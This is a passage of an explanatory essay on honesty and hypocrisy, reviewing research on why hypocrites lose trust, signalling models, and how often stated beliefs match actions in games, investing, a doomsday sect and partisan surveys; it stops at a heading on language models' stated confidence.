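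The decision treats sincerity much as Williams does, as necessary for honesty but not sufficient. It also allows a company to act cautiously without contradicting itself. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a court will find its contracts unlawful and fine it 50 million. It may sincerely say that it believes the contracts are lawful and still set aside 10 million in case it is wrong. An investor who found out about the money would have some reason to suspect that the company was less confident than it sounded, but the company would not have lied.

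A company also doesn't have to report every doubt. Kagan imagined a company that said it believed its conduct was lawful after six senior lawyers had approved the conduct and one junior lawyer had objected. Investors expect some disagreement behind an opinion like that, so the company could normally omit the junior lawyer's objection. If the six senior lawyers had objected and only the junior one had approved, the company would mislead investors by not telling them, even if its directors sincerely agreed with the junior lawyer.

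## Why does a gap between words and deeds cost trust?

Investors who sue over a company's stated opinion have to show that the company misled them. Ordinary listeners need much less before they stop trusting someone, and they may turn against a person for breaking a rule that they themselves don't accept. A man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat, and rather admires vegans, will still think badly of a colleague who lectures the office on veganism and then orders a steak. If he just added together his opinions of the lecture and the steak, he would think better of her than of a colleague who ordered the same steak and said nothing.

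### Condemnation as a signal

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) proposes that condemning an act suggests to listeners that the speaker doesn't commit it, so a speaker who does commit it has gained a good reputation by deception, even if everything she said was true. The paper tests this idea in five studies.

The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes a study in which 619 people read four stories online, about an athlete on drugs, a student who cheated in a chemistry exam, an employee who missed a team deadline and an unfaithful member of a hiking club. In each story, somebody condemned the behaviour. The researchers varied whether the speaker was the character participants would later rate, and whether participants learned how that character behaved. Condemning the behaviour improved the character's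 ratings, but only when participants had no direct information about how the character behaved. They seem to have used the condemnation as a substitute for that information.

In the second study, characters gained more by condemning bad behaviour than by saying outright that they didn't engage in it. Condemnation sounds less self-serving than a direct denial because it seems to be about somebody else. It can also invite retaliation, and *Being good to look good* suggests that this risk makes people take condemnation as more sincere than praise.

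The third study compared hypocrites with liars. Participants thought worse of someone who downloaded music illegally after condemning the practice than of someone who downloaded it after denying that he did. Weiss, Burgmer and Mussweiler (2018) note that participants specifically rated the hypocrite as less trustworthy. This is surprising because the liar had said something false about himself and the hypocrite need not have. A possible explanation is that condemning a practice convinces people more than a denial does that the speaker avoids it.

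The fourth study gives the best evidence for the theory. Participants judged "honest hypocrites", who condemned illegal downloading but admitted that they sometimes did it, no more harshly than people who downloaded music and kept quiet. In the fifth study, hypocrites who instead admitted to an unrelated but equally serious offence were not judged any more leniently for it. So an admission helped only when it corrected the false impression.

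Jillian Jordan, who led the research, concluded that false signalling accounts for all of people's dislike of hypocrites. This goes a little beyond the evidence, since a study can fail to detect a small difference. Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023) also point out in *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* that honest hypocrites still seemed more hypocritical than people who made no moral claims, even though they didn't seem to be seeking credit they hadn't earned.

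All five studies concerned moral standards. A householder who puts the risk of a flood at 30% isn't claiming to be virtuous, so her neighbour may feel less cheated when she doesn't buy a flood barrier. But he can still feel misled if he took her estimate to mean that she would protect her house.

### Later tests of the theory

Other researchers have found that inconsistency alone doesn't make people angry. O'Connor, Effron and Lucas (2020), in *Moral cleansing as hypocrisy*, review experiments in which a person who preached and then lapsed seemed more hypocritical than one who lapsed and then preached. Observers assumed the second person had changed for the better. Advice to "do as I say, not as I've done" also seemed less hypocritical when the adviser had suffered for what she did.

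The same review describes a laboratory study in which job applicants who had committed a minor offence were less likely to be chosen, and more likely to be offered a lower wage, if the offence seemed hypocritical. Someone can give a false impression of their values just by working for a cause. People considered a man a hypocrite if he worked for a road-safety organisation but drove recklessly, because they had taken his job as a sign that he cared about safety.

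O'Connor and colleagues then tested whether people can seem hypocritical without sending a false signal. In seven experiments with 3,468 participants, they described people in industries such as tobacco who secretly did good deeds. A tobacco worker who gave anonymously to an anti-smoking cause seemed more hypocritical than one who gave anonymously to fight obesity, and participants who saw him that way gave him less praise. He could hardly have been trying to impress anyone, but participants thought he was getting a clean conscience he hadn't earned.

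O'Connor and colleagues conclude that people object to undeserved moral benefits in general, not just to false reputations. They make a good case that people use the word "hypocrite" more widely than the false-signal theory allows. But the secret donor has misled nobody, so a customer who finds his donation distasteful has no obvious reason to doubt his word. The false-signal theory is still the better explanation of why hypocrites lose trust.

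In 2007 Valdesolo and DeSteno reported a different, well-known finding about hypocrisy, that people forgive a member of their own group for behaviour they condemn in an outsider. Robertson and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated the work with 610 Americans in newly invented groups and 606 in political ones. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this as a failed replication. Jordan and colleagues made another claim, so the failure doesn't count against theirs, but it is a reason to want experiments from more than one team behind any result in this field.

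### How a penalty can make words credible

Resentment of hypocrites may be useful even when a particular hypocrite does no harm. *The function of hypocrisy norms* (Jeffers and Schaefer, 2025) uses game theory to explain how. In its example, a vegan organisation wants to hire a committed vegan for a comfortable job, and the applicants include both committed vegans and meat-eaters. The employer can't tell them apart, but he can ask them what they believe.

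Let p be the probability that an applicant is a committed vegan. The employer gains 1 from hiring a vegan, 0 from hiring a meat-eater, and a from hiring nobody, where a is between 0 and 1. Either type of applicant gains 1 from getting the job and 0 otherwise. Jeffers and Schaefer's informal explanation uses p for the opposite probability, that the other person flouts the norm, but their formal results depend on the definition given here.

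If applicants can lie without penalty, meat-eaters will claim to be vegans whenever that would get them the job. Everyone then gives the same answer, so the employer learns nothing from it. Hiring an applicant is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, or p, so he should hire only if p is greater than a. Suppose a is 0.5. If 60% of applicants are vegans, he hires one at random and has a 40% chance of getting a meat-eater. If 40% are vegans, he hires nobody, and the real vegans miss out because he can't believe them.

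If a false claim lowers the payoff of the person who makes it by c, a meat-eater who lies and gets the job ends up with 1 − c, while one who tells the truth gets 0. He is still better off lying if c is below 1. Once c is above 1, only vegans claim to be vegans, and the employer can safely hire them. The employer's expected gain is then p + (1 − p)a. With a at 0.5 and 40% of applicants vegan, this comes to 0.7, compared with 0.5 when he couldn't believe anybody.

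Liars don't always get caught, so c is an average. If a meat-eater has a 20% chance of exposure, the penalty for exposure must be more than 5, because 20% of 5 is 1. She would have to lose more than five times what the job is worth, perhaps in friends and future work, so losing the job alone wouldn't be enough. If the chance were 2%, the penalty would have to be more than 50.

Penalties that large would deter honest people too. Jeffers and Schaefer treat a sincere vegan's risk of punishment as practically zero, although they admit in a note that people make mistakes, change their intentions and face false accusations. Suppose there is a 3% chance that somebody will catch her in a lapse and denounce her. With a penalty of 50, her expected loss would be 1.5, which is more than the job is worth, so she would do better not to apply. The norm works well only if observers catch pretenders much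 more often than they catch sincere people who lapse.

A penalty below 1 can also help real vegans, which Jeffers and Schaefer seem to overlook. They conclude that if c is below 1, the employer will hire only when everyone claims to be vegan and p is greater than a. But suppose c and a are both 0.5, 40% of applicants are vegans, and the employer gives each applicant who claims to be vegan a 50% chance of the job. A meat-eater who lies then expects to gain 0.5 and lose 0.5, so she does equally well by lying or telling the truth. If two-thirds of the meat-eaters lie, half of the claims are true, and the employer does equally well whether or not he hires a claimant. No one can do better by acting differently. The employer gains nothing on average, but real vegans have a 50% chance of a job that nobody would otherwise get.

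Jeffers and Schaefer add that people differ in how much they mind blame, so the same punishment will deter some hypocrites and not others. Since punishment has downsides, a society shouldn't try to deter every hypocrite.

Their model shows how a norm against hypocrisy could support trust, but not that the norm exists for that reason, and they leave experimental tests to future work. The model also has only two types of people. A convinced vegan who gives in and eats bacon once a month is neither a perfect vegan nor a pretender, and the employer might be glad to have her. A third limitation is that accusers may not care whether talk is reliable. Jeffers and Schaefer acknowledge that politicians often call their opponents hypocrites just to discredit them.

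### Conduct that backs up words

A penalty falls only on people who get caught, but a speaker can also earn trust in advance by doing something she would be unlikely to do if she didn't believe what she said. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls such acts credibility-enhancing displays in *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation and religion* (2009). He argues that people who learn from others risk picking up beliefs that a speaker doesn't hold but would benefit from spreading, so it helps to watch what the speaker does. A forager who says a mushroom is safe and then eats one has given good evidence that she believes it, because she wouldn't eat it if she thought it was poisonous.

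As with Tabarrok's bets, the act must be a greater burden for a pretender than for a believer. Suppose the vegan organisation asks applicants to spend several weekends working unpaid at an animal sanctuary. If the job is worth 1 to each applicant, and the burden of the work is 0.3 for a vegan and 1.1 for a bored meat-eater, only vegans will do it. This screens out pretenders without anyone having to expose or punish them, but every vegan who gets the job has taken on a burden of 0.3 to prove a belief they already held.

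Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues tested Henrich's idea in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018). They studied a campaign to get households in 58 American towns to install solar panels. Volunteer organisers who had installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8% more households than organisers who had not. Those organisers may also have been keener or better known, so the field data can't show that their example caused the difference. But three randomised survey experiments with 1,805 participants found the same effect. Participants were more willing to install panels when the organiser had done so, because they thought that organiser really believed in the panels' value.

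In *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (2016), Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber report two large online surveys about a climate researcher who recommends flying less, saving energy at home and taking public transport. They varied the description of the researcher's own carbon footprint. Participants found her much less credible when her footprint was large than when it was small, and they were less inclined to say they would cut their own energy use. The effects were large whether or not participants thought climate change was important.

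A second paper by the same team, *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), found that a large footprint also reduced support for the public policies a speaker recommended. The damage was much smaller if the speaker had since reduced her footprint. This resembles the finding that people forgive someone who lapses first and preaches afterwards. Both papers measured what people said they would do or support, which may differ from what they would actually do.

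Participants had better reasons to doubt the researcher's personal advice than her policies. If she says that flying less is easy but flies every week, her listeners have some reason to doubt that. They can learn very little about a carbon tax from her travel. She can consistently fly and vote for the tax, just as an AI developer can keep building while calling for a rule that binds all developers. Her defence is stronger than the developer's, because one traveller's flights make almost no difference to total emissions.

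### The price of a nuanced stance

People who sometimes lie could avoid hypocrisy by saying that lying is sometimes acceptable, which most people believe. When Huppert and colleagues asked 130 people in Chicago parks, only 8% said that lying is never okay, while 87% chose "rarely" or "sometimes". But of 154 people in a university laboratory, 29% said they would publicly take the position that lying is never okay if they wanted to gain people's trust, although only 10% privately held this view.

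A politician can benefit from taking an absolute stance against lying, even if he lies himself. In the first of six main studies, 1,021 participants read about Matthew Johnson, an imaginary politician from their own party. In a television interview, he said either that it is never okay for a politician to lie or that lying is complicated and sometimes okay. Participants then learned that he had made a false claim, for selfish reasons, about where his campaign money came from. The Johnson who had condemned all lying struck participants as more hypocritical but also more moral, and they were more willing to vote for him. The gap in moral ratings was about half a standard deviation in this study and ranged from 0.34 to 0.71 across the first five.

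Huppert and colleagues explain this by saying that participants expected Johnson to lie more often in future if he had said lying was sometimes okay. In a statistical analysis, this expectation lowered his moral rating over four times as much as seeming less hypocritical raised it. The analysis can't prove that the expectation caused the lower rating, because participants gave both judgements in the same survey. But the pattern wasn't just a preference for like-minded people, because participants who thought lying was sometimes okay also marked down speakers who said so.

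These results are consistent with the finding about honest hypocrites. An honest hypocrite says that something is wrong and that she does it anyway, whereas the flexible politician says that lying isn't always wrong, which sounds like an excuse for the lie he is about to tell. Someone who really thinks her lies were wrong can keep her standard and admit that she broke it. Someone who thinks some lies are justified can't honestly say this, and her candour counts against her. The penalty was smaller for speakers who said that lying is "rarely" okay than for those who said "sometimes", so she might do better to say "rarely" if that is what she believes.

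Voters who prefer the absolutist may be making a reasonable guess that politicians who reject all lying lie less often. If such politicians tell half as many lies as the others, one exposed lie doesn't make them the worse choice. Because Johnson was imaginary, the experiment can't show whether the guess is right. Real politicians also have a reason to condemn all lying even if they lie as often as the others, which would make the guess wrong. When Huppert and colleagues surveyed American officials, the officials expected voters to trust them more if they condemned all lying and then lied than if they admitted to a flexible view.

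Jeffers and Schaefer's model penalizes false claims more than true ones, but here a politician who is frank about his views on lying loses more support than one who misstates them. Honest and dishonest politicians will then both say that lying is never okay, and voters will learn nothing from hearing it.

People can also lose trust by honestly changing their minds. In work described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Tamar Kreps and colleagues studied leaders who reversed a position, for example by supporting immigration and later voting to restrict it. Leaders who had defended the original position on moral grounds seemed more hypocritical and lost more support than those who had defended it on practical grounds. This gives leaders a reason to hide that they have learned something new.

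### When distrust is warranted

Rejecting a claim because the speaker doesn't live by it is a fallacy, known as the appeal to hypocrisy or *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* (Pillow, Hale and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a father who tells his teenage son not to text while driving. The son replies that his father talks on the phone at the wheel. Like the daughter's reply to her smoking father, this doesn't address whether the advice is good.

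Pillow and colleagues suspect that people look for hypocrisy when they feel threatened by a message, because discrediting the speaker gives them a way to dismiss it. They first analysed 201 students' accounts of a hypocrite they had met, and found that these involved threats such as rejection, attempts at control and blows to self-esteem. Since they collected only stories about hypocrites, this study can't show that such threats are more common in encounters with hypocrites than in other unpleasant encounters. In a second study of 237 people, those who reported more of these threats also saw more hypocrisy and were more likely to reject the other person's advice. As Pillow and colleagues say, this evidence is only correlational, so it's possible that hypocrites really do treat people worse.

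Some suspicion of hypocrites seems justified. In an experiment in *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025), 61 people chose between earning more money and sparing a stranger electric shocks. At least a week later, they judged how blameworthy it was to choose the money in the same situations. Many blamed others for choices they had made themselves, and those who did so more tended to be less motivated to help other people. But the sample is small, and moral talk can still be informative. In *Being good to look good*, people who described themselves as more moral behaved more fairly when they had a real chance to be selfish, though they also judged others more harshly than themselves, especially if they cared about their status.

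How much a speaker's conduct should matter depends on what the listener is relying on. If a business partner says that debts should be paid on time but always pays his own late, nobody should lend him money without collateral. It doesn't matter whether he is a fraud or means to do better, because the lender needs him to pay. But he may still be right that people should pay on time.

Conduct also matters when the listener has only the speaker's word for a claim. Suppose a mechanic tells a customer that her car needs an expensive brake part for safety, and she then discovers that he drives the same model without one. At first she was 80% confident that he believed what he said. If 10% of mechanics who believed it would go without the part, and 70% of those who didn't, her confidence should fall to about 36%. She should get a second opinion rather than conclude that her brakes are fine, since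 he may be careless about his own safety or unable to afford the part.

The climate researcher's flights, by contrast, are weak evidence about what she believes. Suppose a listener is 95% confident that she believes what she says about global warming. If 80% of researchers who believed it would fly to conferences, and 90% of those who didn't, learning that she flies should lower his confidence only to about 94%. Even if she didn't believe it, thousands of other researchers have measured the same warming, so he would be making a serious mistake if he let her flying change his mind about the climate.

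The father's phone calls are somewhere in between. They are some evidence that he doesn't think using a phone while driving is very dangerous, but his teenage son can look up the accident figures. The son has good reason to put his own phone away and to tell his father to hang up.

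## How often do people act on the beliefs they state?

When someone's conduct doesn't match their words, how much that should count against them depends partly on how often sincere people fail to act on what they say. A mechanic who drives without the brake part he recommends is probably bluffing if such failures are rare, but he may be sincere if they are common. Researchers have looked for such mismatches in laboratory games, investment accounts, a religious movement and political surveys, and have found them much more often in some than in others.

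### Games with a stated belief

Games are convenient for this purpose because the researcher sets the payoffs and so can work out which action fits a stated belief, as long as the players want to win as much as they can. In the game below, one player chooses a row while an opponent she can't see chooses a column. The first number in each cell is her points and the second is his.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
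|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 80, 20 | 60, 50 | 10, 40 |
| Middle | 30, 50 | 70, 20 | 20, 60 |
| Bottom | 20, 40 | 30, 30 | 60, 50 |

Suppose she says there is a 60% chance that he will choose Right and a 20% chance each for Left and Centre. The expected payoff from Top is 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 34 points, compared with 32 for Middle and 46 for Bottom. Bottom is therefore her best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given her stated belief. If she thinks Left and Centre are equally likely, Bottom is best whenever she puts the chance of Right above about 47%.

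Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 games with three options each and say what they expected their opponents to do. On average, players did not choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Someone choosing at random would miss it in two-thirds of them. Even after allowing for random mistakes, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker rejected the idea that players' actions and statements came from the same beliefs.

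They think people see a game differently when they predict an opponent's move than when they choose their own. In *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, Wolff and Folli summarise the pattern. Roughly, players acted as if their opponents were choosing at random, but predicted that their opponents would choose the best response to a random player. In the game above, Top has the highest average payoff for her and Right has the highest for him, both 50 points. She may therefore choose Top and then predict Right when asked, even though her prediction is a good reason to choose Bottom.

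Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found more consistency. In ten games of the same size, 67.2% of actions were best responses to stated beliefs. In some of these games, the two players' points always added up to the same total, so one player could gain only at the other's expense. Including such games probably isn't the main reason for the higher consistency, since Wolff and Folli's list of earlier results puts Rey-Biel's rate at 69% in games with a fixed total and 65% in the others. It may have contributed, because games with a fixed total are simpler. In the other games, a player might also knowingly accept fewer points to help her opponent, and a researcher who assumed she was selfish would wrongly call her inconsistent.

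The rates on that list range from 52% to 89%, but they are hard to compare because the games offer different numbers of actions. A player choosing at random would act on their stated belief half the time with two actions and a third of the time with three. If players follow their beliefs some of the time and otherwise choose at random, the 75% that Nyarko and Schotter found with two actions and the 67% that Rey-Biel found with three would both mean that players followed their beliefs about half the time. By the same calculation, the 52% in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's three-action games would mean 28% of the time, and the 89% that Manski and Neri found with two actions would mean 78%.

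Asking people what they believe may also change what they do. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found that it can change how people play a repeated game. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found mostly insignificant effects in games that people played only once, so being asked is unlikely to explain their result.

### Uncertainty about one's own belief

A player can also seem inconsistent because she has no settled belief to act on. In Wolff and Folli's example, a colleague offers you a bet on your football team. You think the team has a 60% chance of winning, so you accept. On the way home you think about the injured striker and put the chance at 33%. You have learned nothing new, but your estimate keeps changing over the next few days. If someone asked for your estimate when it was low, your answer would contradict your bet.

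Wolff and Folli turn this into a model in which a person has a range of possible estimates in mind and draws one at random each time she has to act or answer a question. Suppose there are two options, and let ε be the chance that a draw favours a different option from the one her average estimate favours. Her action matches her statement if both draws favour the same option, which happens with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². If ε is 20%, this is 68%. She would act against her average estimate only a fifth of the time, but her words and actions would conflict almost a third of the time, because her statements can also go against that estimate.

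In the main experiment, 55 people each did 24 tasks. In each task they chose one of four labelled boxes and won €7 if it was not the box that a randomly chosen participant in an earlier experiment had picked. They then stated the probability that this person had picked each box, and could win another €7 for accuracy. Their best choice was the box they thought the other person was least likely to have picked. When they gave one box a lower probability than all the others, they chose it 68.4% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

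Before choosing, people saw how up to 360 earlier participants had behaved. Wolff and Folli expected more information to make people more consistent, but on average it made no difference. They developed their model only after seeing this result. In the model, information makes someone surer of her view if it agrees with what she already thought, and less sure if it conflicts. They couldn't observe what people had thought beforehand, so they checked whether the box people called least likely was also the least popular one in the information.

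When the two boxes were the same, the estimated rate of best responses rose from about 74% with very little information to 81% with the most. When they differed, it fell from about 62% to 47%. Another possible explanation is that people are careless when little is at stake, such as when two boxes seem almost equally unlikely. People did make more mistakes when less was at stake, but the effect of conflicting information remained after Wolff and Folli accounted for this.

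To test the model on new data, Wolff and Folli asked another 58 people for their probabilities twice, seven seconds apart, with no new information in between. Across six tasks each, people rated the same box least likely both times in only 57% of cases. The researchers had mentioned their interest in whether estimates change, which may have encouraged some people to change theirs. But that wouldn't easily explain why people whose choice had fitted their first answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to repeat that answer.

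A third experiment gave weaker support. People who said they were surer of their probabilities than usual were more likely to act on them, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation of certainty. Wolff and Folli excluded 30 of the 110 participants under a rule set in advance, because at least half the time these people chose the box they had called most likely. Some of them may have thought the aim was to match the other person. If so, misunderstanding could also explain part of the inconsistency in other experiments.

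The model still seems right on an important point. If people can't repeat a probability seven seconds later, we can't reasonably expect their actions to fit it every time. These players don't have a steady conviction to act against, unlike the professor who argues for racial equality and then grades unfairly.

### Investors and their savings

People have a much stronger reason to act on their beliefs when they invest their retirement savings than in these games, where a mistake costs a few euros. *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2021) surveyed clients of Vanguard, a large American investment company, about the returns they expected and compared their answers with what they held in their accounts. More optimistic investors held more shares, but the difference was small on average.

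Giglio and colleagues used 46,419 survey answers from Vanguard clients, collected every two months from February 2017 to June 2020. The average respondent was about 60 years old and had $520,000 at Vanguard. Only 2.5% to 4% of clients answered when Vanguard first contacted them, and those who did were richer and traded more than those who didn't. Investors held about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares for each extra percentage point they expected shares to return over the next year. Someone who expected 10% would hold only 3.5 points more than someone who expected 5%.

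In a standard model by the economist Robert Merton, the best proportion to hold in shares is (E − F)/(γV), where E is the expected return on shares, F is the return on a safe asset, V is the variance of share returns, and γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. Share returns have had a standard deviation of about 20% a year, so V is 0.04. If γ is 4, which is a typical estimate, each extra percentage point of expected return should add 1/(4 × 0.04), or 6.25, percentage points to the proportion held in shares. This is about nine times the increase Giglio and colleagues found.

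Strong dislike of risk does not seem to explain a response of 0.7. For that, γ would have to be about 36, far higher than economists suppose. An investor that cautious would hold only about 4% of her money in shares if she expected them to beat the safe asset by 6 points, whereas the average respondent held 67.5%.

Some of the gap comes from noisy answers, as in the laboratory. Survey respondents stated their expected returns directly and also gave probabilities for various outcomes, and the correlation between the two measures was only 0.49. When Giglio and colleagues used each measure to correct for errors in the other, the estimated response rose from 0.7 to about 1.2 points. If people make similar errors in both answers, the true response would be higher still.

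The response also depends on what kind of investor someone is. These estimates all include the correction for noisy answers:

| Investors | Extra points held in shares for each extra point of expected return |
|---|---|
| Trade less than 0.5% of their portfolio a month | 0.7 |
| Trade more than 4% of their portfolio a month | 1.8 |
| Log in less than once a month | 1.0 |
| Log in at least seven times a month | 1.6 |
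| Have little or no confidence in their forecast | 0.8 |
| Are extremely confident in their forecast | 1.4 |
| Trade often, log in often and are extremely confident, in tax-advantaged accounts | 3.6 |

The last group comes closest to Merton's investor, who pays constant attention and can trade freely. Giglio and colleagues say the group's response is quite close to the benchmark, but the estimate is very imprecise, with plausible values from about 1 to 6.

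Investors may be sensible to ignore small changes in their own forecasts. In Merton's model with risk aversion (γ) of 4, holding the wrong proportion in shares costs the equivalent of 0.08 × d² of the portfolio a year, where d is the error in that proportion. If someone with $520,000 becomes one point more optimistic and does nothing, her error is 6.25 percentage points and costs her about $160 a year. She might accept that to avoid the bother and the tax on her gains. Ignoring a five-point increase would cost her about $4,000 a year, which is much harder to justify.

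Low confidence is another good reason not to act on a belief. A retired teacher who says that shares will return 10% may know that professional investors expect less and are better informed. She can report her own impression without investing her savings based on it. The survey can't distinguish her from someone who fully trusts their own forecast but never gets round to acting on it.

Changes in belief did little to predict when investors traded, but when they did trade, beliefs helped to explain whether they bought or sold. For each extra percentage point of return they expected at the start of a period, they were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to buy shares during it. Because the expectations came before the trades, this is useful evidence that beliefs affect actions, and that investors aren't just talking themselves into optimism about shares they already own. Many investors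 seem to act on their beliefs only when something else prompts them to look at their portfolios.

### A date for the end of the world

Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, predicted that the saved would rise to heaven on 21 May 2011 and that everyone else would suffer until God destroyed the world on 21 October. His station, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars advertising the prediction. If he was right, money would be useless to his followers after 21 May, whether or not they were saved. *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) used this to test whether his followers meant what they said.

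In the two weeks before the date, the researchers recruited people outside Camping's Bible study and kept 23 members of Family Radio in their analysis. They also recruited 29 Seventh-day Adventists for comparison, who expect a day of judgement too but think nobody can know when it will come. Each participant saw 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500 and circled every amount she would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. The researchers then tossed one coin or four, so her choices had a 50% or a 6% chance of counting. If her choices counted, the researchers drew a ball. She got the amount on it in four weeks if she had circled it, and $5 at once if she hadn't. Her circles couldn't change the amount on the ball, so she had no financial reason to hide her preferences.

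All but one of the Family Radio members preferred $5 today to $500 in four weeks. The exception would give up the $5 for $200 in four weeks, and the typical Adventist would do so for $7.

Augenblick and colleagues used the Adventists' choices to estimate how much people dislike waiting for money. If $7 in four weeks is worth $5 today, a dollar in four weeks is worth 5/7 of a dollar today. Someone who is indifferent between $5 today and $500 in four weeks must then see only a 5/(500 × 5/7), or 1.4%, chance of being able to use the later money. If only money mattered to them, the Family Radio members who turned down $500 must have been at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy.

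The Adventists' choices also help rule out some other explanations. If people had found the task confusing or doubted that the researchers would pay, the Adventists should have turned down the later money too. Everybody also chose privately, so members weren't showing off to one another.

But the figure of 98.6% is less secure than it looks, because money wasn't the only thing members had to consider. In Augenblick and colleagues' model, believers think that only complete faith will earn them a place in heaven. A member with private doubts might still feel that circling $500 would betray God. Refusing every amount also cost little. The researchers put the average value of the draw at $79 for someone who circled every amount above $5. Someone who circled nothing gave up about $74 of that if her choices counted, which is an average of $37 with one coin and less than $5 with four. Members chose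 similarly in both cases, but with only 23 of them and such small sums, the experiment was unlikely to find an effect of cost. Augenblick and colleagues say that ethics rules prevented them from offering more.

Recruitment may also have affected the results. About half of those who approached the table declined after reading the consent form. Some in both groups refused because the task seemed like gambling or work on the Sabbath. They were probably the stricter believers, so their absence is unlikely to have made the members' faith look stronger than it was.

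Even so, the choices are good evidence of sincerity. A person who professed belief in the prophecy only to please her friends could have circled the large amounts without the group finding out. The experiment also shows that acting on a false belief doesn't always correct it. When the predicted hour passed, members of an online forum suggested that the event would happen at midnight in Jerusalem. When that passed too, somebody pointed out that they had forgotten daylight saving time. Two days after the date, Camping announced that a spiritual judgement had taken place.

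### Partisan answers

Political surveys produce a different kind of mismatch, because some people may not believe their own answers. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say, falsely, that the budget deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say, also falsely, that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. Some respondents may be misinformed, while others may be answering to show support for their party, which political scientists call expressive responding.

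Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, paid some people for correct answers to factual questions about politics. In one experiment, this reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by about 60%. Paying for correct answers and a smaller amount for admitting "I don't know" reduced it by about 80%. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, found that Democrats and Republicans described the economy more similarly when the researchers paid them to be accurate or simply appealed to them to be accurate.

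Even with small payments for correct answers, some partisans may still give answers they don't believe because those answers flatter their party. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the correct one earns $1, and a partisan gets 25 cents' worth of pleasure from choosing the one that flatters her party. If she thinks the flattering answer has a 40% chance of being right, it is worth 65 cents to her and the other is worth 60 cents, so she will choose the flattering one even though she thinks it is probably wrong. She will switch only if she thinks its chance of being right is below 37.5%.

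Payments can also make sincere people say things they don't believe. A Republican who believes that Democrats stole the 2020 election knows that the researchers will probably mark this answer wrong, so he may say they didn't to get the money. The gap between the parties' answers would then shrink because people wanted the money rather than because they were answering more honestly. Malka and Adelman (2023) review the research in *Expressive Survey Responding* and warn against concluding that partisans don't mean the alarming things they say.

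Fahey (2023), in *The Big Lie*, found that encouraging Republicans and independents to answer accurately barely changed how often they endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Graham and Yair (2024), in *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, tried several methods of detecting insincere answers and found little sign that Republicans were only pretending to believe in the fraud. Insincere answers given to support a party seem to explain much less of the disagreement about the election than of the disagreement about old economic statistics, where they seem to explain a good deal.

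Household spending offers another test. *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending* (Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou, 2023) found that Americans become more optimistic about the economy when their own party wins the White House, and that this effect has grown over time. If the winning party's supporters expected to be richer, they should have spent more than the losing party's supporters, but records of household spending showed no such difference.

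One explanation is that people gave those answers to show support for their political side. Another is that they meant what they said about the national economy but didn't expect it to change their own income much. A shop assistant can sincerely expect faster growth under a new president and still expect to earn the same wage next year, so she has no reason to buy a new car.

Investment depends more directly than spending does on what people expect of the economy as a whole, and partisans do seem to invest according to their beliefs. Meeuwis, Parker and colleagues report in *Belief Disagreement and Portfolio Choice* (2022) that after Donald Trump's victory in 2016, investors who were probably Republicans moved money into shares, while those who were probably Democrats moved it into safer assets. This is hard to explain if partisans only pretend to be optimistic, so the lack of extra spending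 is weak evidence that people were insincere.

### What predicts a match

Granados Samayoa and Albarracín (2025), in *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence*, report that beliefs and behaviour are generally only weakly related. They cite a review of many earlier reviews that found an average correlation of 0.17, with 0.11 for health behaviour and 0.07 for environmental behaviour. Suppose half of a group holds a belief and half behaves as the belief would suggest. A correlation of 0.17 means that about 58% of the believers behave that way, compared with about 42% of the others. With a correlation of 0.07, the figures are about 53% and 47%.

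These correlations don't measure how often people contradict themselves. Suppose everyone in a street puts the risk of a flood between 12% and 90%, and a barrier is worth buying if the risk is above 10%. If they all buy one, their behaviour is consistent with their beliefs, but there is no correlation between the risk they state and what they do. They would also be consistent if nobody bought a barrier because nobody could afford one. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín make a similar point about health, where people's behaviour depends mainly on whether they have access to health services.

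Their own theory is that a belief affects what someone does only if she draws a conclusion from it about how to act. They think people are more likely to do this when they are deciding what to do than when they are just gathering information. This fits the investors, whose beliefs mattered most when they were trading anyway. It may also help explain the players who predicted their opponents' moves well but didn't use their predictions.

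Granados Samayoa and Albarracín also distinguish beliefs by how far they are from an action. Some beliefs are only about whether a thing exists, such as "climate change is real". Others describe it, such as "the vaccine is safe", or say what it will lead to, such as "getting vaccinated will protect my family". Beliefs about what something will lead to take the fewest steps to act on. The researchers predict that long chains of reasoning will break down more often than short ones, especially when people have a lot on their minds. For example, someone with a 70% chance of completing each step would act on a belief one step away 70% of the time, but on a belief three steps away only about 34% of the time.

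Testing this theory would require experiments that vary people's goals and the length of the chain separately, because people who hold beliefs close to an action may care more about the subject. If the theory is right, a neighbour who wants the householder to protect her home shouldn't try to persuade her that the risk of a flood is 40% rather than 30%, since both figures are well above her threshold. He would do better to tell her that a barrier would keep the water out and where she can buy one.

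## Do language models act on the confidence they state?

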